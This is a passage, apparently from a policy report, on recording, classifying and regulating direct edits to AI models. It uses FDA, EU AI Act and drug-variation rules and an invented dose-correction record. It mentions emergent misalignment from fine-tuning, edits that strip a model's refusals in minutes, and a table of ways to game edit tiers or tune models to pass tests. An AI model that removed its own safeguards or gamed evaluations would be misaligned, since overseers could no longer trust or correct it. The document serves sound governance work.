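A record of the method, the layer and the settings lets another engineer repeat the edit. For ROME, the settings are the subject, the new answer and the statistics used to compute the matrix C. For a fine-tune, they are the training examples, the objective and the number of steps. Recording the size of the edit helps engineers compare two versions of it, provided the record also states how the size was measured. For example, a rank-one edit to a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix can change all 67 million entries, but 20,480 numbers are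 enough to describe it completely.

A reviewer needs the stated purpose of an edit to tell intended effects from off-target ones. If a model starts refusing more questions about medicines, for example, that may be the goal of the edit or a fault. The editor also needs to keep the data used for the edit so that a reviewer can check it for wrong answers, because a modest share of them can cause broad misbehaviour.

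Feature edits need extra fields because they leave the hash of the weights unchanged. The record should give the version of the feature dictionary (the sparse autoencoder or other source of the directions), because feature 4,812 in one autoencoder may be unrelated to feature 4,812 in another. It should give the strength of the edit and whether the program adds the direction or clamps it, since the same setting can strengthen a feature in one case and weaken it in the other. It must also state the layer, tokens and requests to which the edit applies. Hashing the vector and the configuration file gives these settings the same protection as the weights.

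### The six-dimension taxonomy as a vocabulary

The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues offers standard terms for much of this. It describes each of its 48 techniques along six dimensions, and the table shows the entries for two of them.

| Dimension | Question | Knowledge editing | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What changes? | Weights, through training or direct calculation | Internal activity during use |
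| Goal | Why? | Update knowledge | Safety, for example |
| Data | What does it require? | A small labelled set | An unlabelled or small labelled set |
| Persistence | How long does it last? | Permanent, unplanned | Temporary |
| Scope | How much of the model? | Part of it | Activations only |
| Model type | What kind of model? | Language and multimodal models | Language and multimodal models |

Afdideh and colleagues show the benefit of a more specific record with an invented changelog entry for a medical system. In it, the developer reports fine-tuning the model on recent hospital data to improve performance and incorporate new clinical guidelines. An auditor could not tell whether the original weights had changed, or whether the model had learned the guidelines or looked them up. The rewritten entry lists two changes: a new adapter on top of frozen weights, and an updated collection of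 documents from which the system retrieves the guidelines. Each change can then be tested and rolled back separately.

The taxonomy's six categories work well as headings, but they can't identify a specific edit. Correcting zorvadine's limit to 40 mg and mistakenly setting it to 400 mg would produce the same six entries. The "part of the model" entry describes where the model's numbers changed, which is a poor guide to how many answers changed. The "mechanism" entry omits the training objective, so a record of unlearning has to state separately that the developer reversed that objective.

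Feature edits are particularly hard to classify as temporary or persistent. Steering counts as temporary because its effect on the activations disappears after each request, but a provider may apply the same stored vector to every request for a year. Afdideh and colleagues therefore treat a maintained store of steering vectors as a persistent, versioned part of the system, and a change record should do the same.

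### Evidence, approval and reversal

The editor should write down the predicted off-target effects before testing. Otherwise it is easy to test only what the edit was meant to fix, or to explain away a surprise afterwards. The test results should include failed attempts and individual answers as well as scores. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that a shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of explanations grounded in the evidence from 56% to 72%. Because they had kept the answers, they could see that the 72% figure left out eight explanations that cited nothing. Counting those as failures lowered it to 65%. They could not reproduce another of their published figures, 57%, partly because nobody had kept the answers behind it.

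Naming the approver makes one person answerable for the decision and shows whether that person also made the edit. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's plan, the person who decides on a release cannot be the only reviewer of their own research. Recording the approval and release dates and the services that use the edited model shows which users could have received which answers.

How to reverse an edit depends on how it was made. A provider can unload an adapter or switch off a steering vector, but reversing an edit inside a layer usually requires the complete earlier file. Subtracting a rank-one change may leave small rounding differences, in which case the file's hash will not match the original. The provider should therefore keep the old file and test restoring it before releasing the edited model.

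### What device makers keep when they do not submit

US medical device makers have long kept records of changes that no regulator approved in advance. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When a maker changes such a device and concludes that it needs no new 510(k), it can document the change in a "letter to file", which it does not send to the FDA. The letter belongs to the maker's own quality system, as National Law Review's *Letter to File or New 510(k)?* explains.

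FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) describes the reasoning a device maker should document. The maker first considers whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including through unintended consequences, and makes an initial decision about whether to submit a 510(k). It compares the changed device with the version FDA last cleared, which may be several changes back. Calling the change a "hot fix" or a "tweak" doesn't affect the decision. Routine testing then has to confirm the decision, and the maker must reconsider it if a result is unexpected. The maker must show its records to an FDA investigator on request.

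The worked examples in FDA's companion guidance on device changes in general show how short such a record can be. In one, a maker reshapes the grip of an ultrasound probe for comfort. FDA answers five numbered questions yes or no, with reasons where needed, and ends with the decision "Documentation".

The 2017 guidance cites a quality-system rule that has since changed. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote the rule around ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The revised text is now federal law and appears in the eCFR as *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). Like the old rule, ISO 13485 requires makers to review and approve design changes before implementing them and to keep records of the review and approval.

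A letter to file does not make a decision correct, but it can let an outsider find the exact step at which the reasoning failed. In October 2022, three months after FDA cleared its patient-monitoring software, Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions added a function for silencing alarms. One question in its assessment was whether this changed a control mechanism, and the company answered "No". After an inspection in February 2026, FDA objected to that answer in a warning letter, *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026), because users might miss alarms for life-threatening conditions.

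RAPS's *FDA warns firms for marketing unauthorized devices, shoddy complaint handling* describes a maker of breathing devices whose 2016 documentation contained no risk assessment of software changes made between 2018 and 2025.

In *A note too far* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics used AI to classify 3,612 FDA warning letters and counted 64 in which the agency rejected a maker's decision not to submit a change. Of these, 14 involved software and none concerned retraining a cleared model. The count is weak evidence that makers usually decide correctly, because it covers only public letters and inspectors never open most of the files. Innolitics also sells advice on these decisions. For AI models, the part of this practice most worth copying is the list of questions with a reasoned answer to each, which lets a later reviewer challenge one step without reconstructing the whole decision.

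### What users need to know

Users can still fail to understand an edit when its record is complete. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases where a system changes its answer to a question and its users cannot understand why. They call this update opacity. The information may not exist, may be in a document that nobody has time to read, or may be too technical to help the person making the decision.

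Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is an invented system that advises emergency doctors on whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but makes it recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. The doctors have spent eight months learning when to trust the system, and part of that experience is now out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short notice on the doctors' screen: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One click would show which recommendations had changed and in which direction. Auditors would get a separate log with the validation results and technical details, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice.

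To decide which updates deserve a notice, they propose a threshold. If m(t) is the list of a system's measured properties at time t, the provider informs users when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where t₀ is the time of deployment, tᵢ the time of the update, Δ a measure of distance such as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε the chosen threshold. This spares users a notice about every trivial update, but it suits direct edits badly. Suppose a provider measures accuracy on 10,000 medical questions, five of them about zorvadine. Correcting all five raises accuracy by 0.0005, far below any practical threshold, although every pharmacist who uses the assistant needs to know. The rule would work only if the provider also measured the zorvadine answers separately. It has a second gap, because withdrawing an edit returns the system to its starting point and the distance to zero. Users who had got used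 to the edited version would hear nothing.

If a user might act differently because of a direct edit, or might already have acted on the old answer, they need to know what changed, when, and whether to recheck earlier advice. The layer number and the hash can stay in the auditors' log.

### A completed record for the dose correction

The record below continues the zorvadine case. All its details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

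| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model before | Snapshot med-2026-08-20, hash 7c1e…a904 |
| Model after | Snapshot med-2026-11-12, hash e35b…17d2 |
| Purpose | Change the maximum daily dose of zorvadine from 60 mg to 40 mg, following the regulator's notice of 2 November 2026 |
| Method | ROME, applied first to "zorvadine" and then to the brand name "Zorvex" |
| Layer and size | Second feed-forward matrix of layer 17; 40,960 numbers describe the two changes |
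| Active feature edits | None |
| Data | Regulator's notice; 50 random openings for each name; key statistics from 100,000 Wikipedia samples; all files stored with hashes |
| Predicted off-target effects | Written 9 November, before testing: the old limit may survive in questions about numbers of tablets; doses of 14 medicines in the same class may shift |
| Test: maximum dose | 40 mg in 200 of 200 answers with the generic name and 196 of 200 with the brand name; a first attempt without the brand-name edit managed 23 of 200 |
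| Test: numbers of tablets | 161 of 200 answers correct; 199 of 200 with the new limit also in the system prompt |
| Test: related medicines | 700 questions about 14 medicines; no dose changed |
| Test: 4-bit phone version | 60 mg in 88 of 200 answers; not released |
| Approval | 11 November, by the head of clinical safety, who took no part in the edit. Reason: the old model always gives an unsafe limit. Conditions: add the limit to the assistant's system prompt and warn other companies about questions on numbers of tablets |
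| Where served | From 12 November, 09:00 UTC: the provider's assistant and the alias med-latest. Excluded: customers who have chosen the old snapshot, and the phone app, which declines questions about zorvadine doses |
| Reversal | Point the alias back to the old snapshot and check its hash; keep the limit in the system prompt, because the old model answers 60 mg |
| Notice to users | Maximum daily dose of zorvadine is now 40 mg, previously 60 mg. Recheck advice given before 12 November. Check any answer about numbers of tablets against the 40 mg limit |

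The provider could instead have published a single line, "12 November: improved accuracy of medicine information." Suppose a pharmacist then learns that on 13 November another company's app told a patient that three 20 mg tablets a day were safe. The line does not identify the medicine or the old limit, so the pharmacist cannot tell whether the change affected the advice.

The provider would be little better off with only the changelog line. With the record and a logged hash, it can tell which of two causes applies. If the app was still using the old snapshot, the other company has to move to the new one. If the app was already using the new snapshot, the patient ran into a weakness that the tests had found in 39 of 200 answers, and the company should add the limit to its system prompt. From the changelog line alone, the provider could not tell which had happened, and an auditor could not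 learn who had approved the release despite those 39 failures.

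## When the law treats an edited model as a new or modified one

In the European Union, a direct edit can legally turn a product into a new system while the model inside it stays the same. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems (complete products) separately from general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many different products. A high-risk system becomes new if an unplanned change affects its compliance or alters its purpose. For general-purpose models, the European Commission mainly looks at how much computing power another company used to modify the model. A small edit can meet the first test, but it uses less than 1/100,000 of the computing power needed to meet the second.

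### The test for high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

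Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines "substantial modification", and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how that definition would work in practice. The paper is part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Its members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or advised on the series.

The definition begins with "a change to an AI system", which covers far more than changes to the weights. Schnurr lists fine-tuning, unlearning, revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that may alter a system's risks. Steering is not on the list, but it also changes the system's behaviour, so the difference between weight edits and feature edits matters little under this definition.

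The change must come "after its placing on the market or putting into service". An edit made a week before launch belongs to the initial assessment, but the same edit a week after launch may be a substantial modification. Trials on live users are harder to classify. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which Article 60 regulates separately for high-risk systems. A provider that sends a few users to an edited version therefore can't assume that the trial falls outside the Act.

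The change must also be one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after release. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider can easily write that dose limits will be updated, but assessing the effects in advance is much harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably bounds how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

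Finally, the change must have one of two results. The first is that it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. The article sets no minimum size and does not require compliance to get worse. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and covers a change that "may affect" compliance. Read literally, this would include almost any edit to a model's answers. Schnurr wants official guidance to narrow it to significant effects on performance, bias or robustness, and to new functions that create new or greater risks.

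The other possible result is a change to the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. Correcting a dose wouldn't change that purpose, but turning a medicines assistant into a tool for sorting emergency patients would. The terms of service alone don't determine the purpose. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't use them to exclude high-risk uses that its marketing or examples promote.

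Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses videos. This is probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are less clear:

- using the system for every advertised job;
- retraining it on the latest year of applications;
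- changing the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist;
- replacing the general-purpose model underneath with a newer one.

Adjusting the scores most resembles a direct edit, since the risks may shift although nobody has touched the code or the training data.

The definition also applies to one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and other products use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The risk software's supplier recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. Yet the other products now receive estimates unlike those their makers tested with, and the ward alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them.

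### What follows from a substantial modification, and from when

The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, that party becomes the provider. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act, does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This may lighten the burden, but for a direct edit, most of the work is identifying the unaffected aspects.

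Suppose the zorvadine assistant is a medical device that needs outside assessment. If the provider's first assessment covered corrections to dose limits, the edit is not a substantial modification. If it did not, the provider could argue that the edit is maintenance, since the Blue Guide treats software updates that way when they don't affect compliance. An inspector could reply that the edit changed accuracy, which is one of the requirements. The text allows both readings, and when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

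Providers have some time before this question becomes urgent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Cuatrecasas adds in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the regulation clarifies the grace period for systems already on the market. This period ends when a system's design changes significantly, so a large enough edit could bring an older product under the Act.

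### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act has no equivalent of Article 3(23) for general-purpose models. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, such a model has no "intended purpose" that a change could alter. The European Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

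Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission asks whether

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the training compute of the modification and C_orig that of the original model, both counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

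A modifier often doesn't know C_orig, because the provider has kept it secret. If the modifier can't estimate it either, a fixed figure replaces it:

- For a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

One of these starting figures is the amount of compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the other is the amount above which the Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose. Most models in each class have used more compute than the figure for that class, so a modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model used usually faces a stricter threshold than one who does.

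The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Any changes the original provider makes to its own model after the main training run, before or after release, count as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission's consultation draft also applied the one-third figure to providers' own new versions, but the final guidelines dropped this, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, it may be unclear who is modifying it. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case judgement and suggest looking at who controls the weights.

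### How far below the line a direct edit falls

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute of a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 7 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations to train, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²³.

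For a rank-one edit, the guidelines' other formula is more convenient. It multiplies the number of processors, their running time in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. One minute on one H100 at full use, with the guidelines' figure of 989 trillion operations a second, comes to 60 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is about 3.5 million times too small to meet the threshold.

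This leaves out the matrix C in ROME's formula. Computing C means running 100,000 Wikipedia samples of perhaps 1,000 tokens each through the model once, without training, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table includes this generous estimate.

| Change to the model | Operations | Times below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 million |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 million |
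| Rank-one edit, including the Wikipedia statistics | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 140,000 |
| Steering vector added during use | None that update weights | No finite number |

A company would have to make about 3.5 million rank-one edits to reach the threshold, but 1,000 in a row wrecked the models in the tests described earlier. The fine-tuning row assumes a dataset the same size as those that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. With ordinary fine-tuning, P cancels out of the comparison, so the modifier of this model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens of new text to become a provider.

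When a developer averages the weights of two models, the guidelines' annex counts the compute used to train both toward the new model's cumulative total, although the averaging itself takes almost none. If the same rule applies to modifications, a few minutes spent merging in another large model could make a company a provider.

### Whether compute is the right measure

The Commission defends the compute criterion largely on grounds of convenience. A company can estimate compute before starting, without running any tests, so it can know in advance whether it will take on a provider's duties. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to involve a great deal of new data, which is the subject of the duties on copyright and training summaries. It concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", though large reinforcement-learning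 runs might reach it. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that post-training took 40% of all the compute behind OpenAI's o1, which would be two thirds of the compute used before post-training.

In their response to the consultation draft, Hacker and Holweg accept the compute threshold but object to using it alone. They point to emergent misalignment, and add that changes to filters or system prompts may involve no training compute. They considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests prove otherwise, but thought this would burden small companies too heavily.

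The proposal adds "consequence scanning" to the compute test. The company modifying the model lists the ways the changed model could fail, using an engineering method that ranks failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The company becomes a provider if it crosses the one-third compute threshold or if the scan reveals a major new or increased risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. If the increased risk is systemic, the stricter duties for the most advanced models also apply.

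Their examples show where the two tests give different results. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally be insubstantial. Fine-tuning on news reports of crimes could lead a model to accuse innocent people, so it would count as substantial even if it used little compute. Altering the weights behind a model's refusals would typically count as substantial too. A system that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive passes the scan, but one that uses a nuclear regulator's files might not.

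Under this test, the zorvadine correction would be insubstantial if another company made it. Hacker and Holweg regard a change as insubstantial when it worsens one risk but reduces those that matter most to the system's purpose, and the correction removes an answer that could cause an overdose. An edit that mistakenly set the limit to 400 mg would use the same compute but should fail the scan, if somebody noticed the mistake.

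That proviso is the proposal's weakness. A scan finds only the dangers people think to look for, and before 2025 few engineers would have expected training on insecure code to make a chatbot recommend violence. The company also runs the scan itself, even though it takes on new legal duties if it finds something. The scan would catch openly dangerous edits that the compute rule misses, but it can't replace tests of the edited model.

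Pacchiardi and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest comparing an edited model's abilities with those of the original and treating the edited model as new if the difference exceeds a threshold set by policymakers. They are open to proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data, but only after experiments have shown that these predict changes in behaviour for each common technique. They also warn that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can change behaviour by very different amounts. The Commission's guidelines cite no such experiments for the one-third figure.

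Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish changes to a model from system-level techniques such as steering, and this distinction is important in law. Unlearning could produce a new model, while a steered model would remain the same one however much its answers changed. They leave open how far regulators should take system-level components into account, but if regulators ignored them, a company could avoid the test by steering its model. Their preferred measure would also miss a model that kept all its abilities but became malicious, because they leave changes in a model's tendencies to future work.

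The European Commission's texts do not fully agree on how firm the one-third compute threshold is. The guidelines make a significant change in the model the legal criterion, treat the threshold as only indicative, and require each case to be assessed individually. On that reading, a tiny edit that removed a model's safeguards could make its editor a provider. But the *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates these with crossing the threshold. A company that relies on the FAQ will probably be safe for now. A company that removes safeguards with an edit that uses little compute has less reason for confidence, because the guidelines allow the Commission to act.

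### Who has to document the edit

A company whose modification exceeds the threshold must document only that change, including any new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the full requirements for risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

Below the threshold, the guidelines require nothing of the modifier. The original provider has to document its own work, but it may never learn what others did to a copy of its model. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech. A chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so if only the original provider has duties, nobody has to assess or record the change. The high-risk rules will close part of this gap when they start to apply, because a high-risk system needs technical documentation whatever model it contains. Until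 then, and for all other systems, a customer who wants to know about small edits has to ask for this in the contract.

When a provider edits its own model, the edit does not make the model new, but the provider's continuing duties apply to every edit, however small. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life. For a model with systemic risk, it must also continuously assess and reduce the risks, with more thorough work before key decisions. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

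The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Companies that sign it agree to update a model's documentation when something relevant changes and to keep the earlier versions. For a model with systemic risk, they also submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change materially undermines that explanation, the company must redo the risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. Because this requirement depends on how the change affects the explanation, a rank-one edit could trigger it while a long but harmless fine-tune might not. The company has to decide whether the explanation still holds, which it can hardly do without testing the edited model.

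### Liability for edits below the line

A modifier with no duties as a provider may still have to pay for the harm it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until December 2026 to write into national law, covers software. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to consumers' property or loss of their data, but a modifier is liable only for the part it changed. An original maker that modifies its own product remains liable for the resulting defects, even if it first sold the product years earlier.

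Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same here as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would make the choice of test more important. Suppose a company edits a copy of the medicines model, sets the zorvadine limit too high, and a patient takes an overdose. The company would not be a manufacturer under a compute test, but it probably would be under Hacker and Holweg's own test. In either case, the patient could sue under national negligence law. The court would then ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a record of what it tested before release would be important evidence.

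### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The law does not define how much modification is substantial, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

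This lets a developer choose a test that suits its own methods, and outsiders can read and criticise the choice. But the developer may also choose compute as the test, which would miss an edit that removed a model's refusals in under a minute. A test based on whether earlier safety results still held would catch that edit.

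## How much notice or approval an edit should need

A provider should set the level of approval an edit needs based on the harm it could do if it went wrong. Test results can raise that level but shouldn't lower it. Regulators of drugs and medical devices follow much the same principle. Few direct edits reach the legal thresholds for a new or modified model, so providers usually have to run such a scheme themselves.

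### The tiers for drugs

A notification tier is a class of change defined by what a company must tell the regulator, or get approved, and when. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) sets out the US tiers for drugs. It classifies a manufacturing change as major, moderate or minor depending on whether its potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency is substantial, moderate or minimal. In every tier, the company must assess a manufacturing change's effects before distributing the changed drug.

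The European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025) set out the EU equivalents. According to EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*, they have applied since 15 January 2026, a year after the revised regulation on which they are based began to apply. The table matches the tiers of the two systems and lists an example from the rules for each.

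| When the company may go ahead | US tier and example | EU type and example |
|---|---|---|
| After approval | Major: adding a step to an aseptic (germ-free) process | Type II: a new factory makes the active substance by a substantially different chemical route |
| 30 days after notice, unless the regulator objects | Moderate: relaxing a quality limit to match an official compendium | Type IB: a new site sterilises the active substance by a standard European method |
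| At once, with immediate notice | Moderate, in a designated category: strengthening a dosage instruction to make use safer | Type IA with immediate notification: a new factory makes the active substance to the same specification by the same process |
| At once, with a later report | Minor, in the annual report: reducing an ingredient that affects only the colour | Type IA: a new site grinds the active substance to the same particle size |

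The US and EU categories in the third row match only loosely, because a US company must wait until the FDA has received the notice before making the change, while an EU company makes the change first and notifies the regulator straight afterwards. For other Type IA changes, EU companies can wait up to 12 months to notify, and since January 2025 they have had to collect these changes in an annual update, according to *New variations regulation* (2025) from HPRA, the Irish medicines regulator.

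All four EU examples involve a new site, and the tier depends on what that site does to the active substance. Adding a site therefore has no fixed tier, and fine-tuning and steering shouldn't have one either.

In the EU, a change that appears on no list is Type IB by default, so a company can't get the lightest treatment for a change the regulator failed to foresee. The authority then has seven days to check the classification, and can move the change up to Type II if the change may significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy. When a company submits several changes together, the strictest type among them applies to the whole group. If the authority rejects a Type IA change that the company has already made, the company has to stop using it. Releasing a change before reporting it therefore makes sense only if the company can withdraw it.

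### Established conditions

A company using tiers also needs to know which details of its product count as a change. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, addressed this in *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), usually called Q12. Q12 defines established conditions as "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality". In practice they form a list of materials, equipment, settings and tests. A company that changes an item on the list must report the change in the tier assigned to that item. The rest of the application is supportive information, which the company can change without telling anyone as long as it keeps records that an inspector can check.

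The length of the list depends on what a company knows about its process. FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021) gives an invented example of a powder-blending step. A company that has tested only particles of 20 to 50 micrometres needs prior approval to go outside that range. If it has tested 5 to 200 micrometres and found that the powder still mixes evenly, it needs only a moderate notification to go outside the wider range.

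Monitoring can also shorten the list. Blending speed is normally an established condition, but a company that measures the mixture continuously with an infrared sensor can adjust the speed without reporting it, because the sensor would detect a badly mixed batch. The sensor method then becomes an established condition, and replacing it needs prior approval. Some items stay in the top tier however much the company knows. In a second example, on antibody production, changing the test for microbial contamination always needs prior approval because contamination at that stage would be so serious.

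FDA's *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guidance on applying Q12 in the US, makes drawing up such a list voluntary, but a company that proposes its own must justify leaving out anything the agency would usually include. The European Commission's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020) pointed out that EU law at the time had no such term and that companies had to follow the EU's own categories.

For an edited model, the established conditions could be the weight file, the numerical precision, the system prompt, every active feature edit with its strength, and the safety tests with their pass marks. The number of random openings that an engineer used to compute a ROME key would be supportive information. The sensor example suggests that a provider that checks every dose the model gives could relax its rules on how engineers edit doses, if any change to the checker then needed prior approval.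 The comparison is limited because a powder blend has only one property that matters at this step, whereas a model could also become ruder or more willing to help a thief, which a dose checker would not detect.

### The significance test for devices

The US rule for 510(k) devices sets a single threshold. A maker must submit a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or that makes a major difference to its intended use. The effect can be positive or negative, so a change meant to reduce a known risk probably needs a submission too. Because of the word "could", the maker has to submit if the risk assessment finds that a significant effect is possible, even when every routine test goes well.

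The FDA advises device makers to judge software risks by severity alone when they can't estimate the probability of harm. Software failures tend to be systematic, so the usual statistics for random breakdowns don't apply. The same is true of an edited model, because one bad edit can make it give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the question.

In the agency's examples, the size of a change matters little. Replacing a company logo on every screen may alter many software modules, but it probably needs no submission. In another example, the maker of a surgical robot widens the limits at which the robot stops moving, because the safety system has been stopping it needlessly. The maker must submit this change even though its own analysis finds the new limits safe, because those limits protect patients from serious injury. An edit that makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests is much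 like this change, since it also loosens a safeguard to reduce false alarms.

Under the device guidance, a maker can usually just document a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specification, but it must first check whether the change has other effects. FDA warns that this check is harder in loosely structured code, where a change in one part is more likely to affect another. A neural network has no modules with clear boundaries between behaviours, so providers of AI models should use these shortcuts sparingly.

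### Ways to sort edits, and ways to game them

A provider could sort edits by many properties besides possible harm, but each would give an engineer in a hurry some way to get an edit into a tier that requires less notice or approval.

| Criterion | Its appeal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Easy to record | Store a steering vector as a bias, or run a bias as a steering vector, whichever has the lighter rules |
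| Compute | Known in advance | Use a rank-one edit, or divide a long fine-tune into short ones |
| Layer | Easy to check in the file | Edit a neighbouring layer, or spread the change over several |
| Purpose | Shows what the editor cares about | Call weaker refusals "improved helpfulness" |
| Exposed users | Limits the immediate harm | Start with 1% of users and treat each expansion as a small change |
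| Reversibility | Shortens the harm | Keep the old file and call every edit reversible |
| Measured behaviour | Closest to what users experience | Choose easy tests, or adjust the edit until it passes |

An edit's method, compute and layer describe how somebody made it. Small edits can have wide effects, so criteria based on these, like the European Commission's one-third compute rule, would fail even if nobody tried to game them.

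The purpose of an edit is a more useful guide, because an edit meant to change a safeguard needs scrutiny. But a harmless purpose is weak evidence that an edit is safe, since the worst effects are often unintended. The number of users and the ease of reversal can justify releasing an edit slowly, but they are poor reasons to skip approval. A provider can restore the old weights in minutes, but that won't undo harm the edit has already caused, such as a patient taking the wrong dose.

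Measured behaviour is the best of these criteria, but it is also the one people have the most reason to game. It is also hard to apply in practice, because the tier determines how much testing an edit needs, so the provider has to choose the tier before testing.

### The three-trigger proposal

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores what AI companies disclose and proposes replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. The scheme is based mainly on measured behaviour.

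- A capability trigger applies when an edit moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous ability that the model lacked. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation required by Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk. The change may also reopen the model's legal classification under Article 25.
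- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. One sign would be that the model follows a required output format less often. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the tools it can use. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period, whether or not anyone has measured an effect.

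Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They also warn that providers may optimise for the reference tests while the model drifts in ways those tests don't measure. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders run secret tests, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

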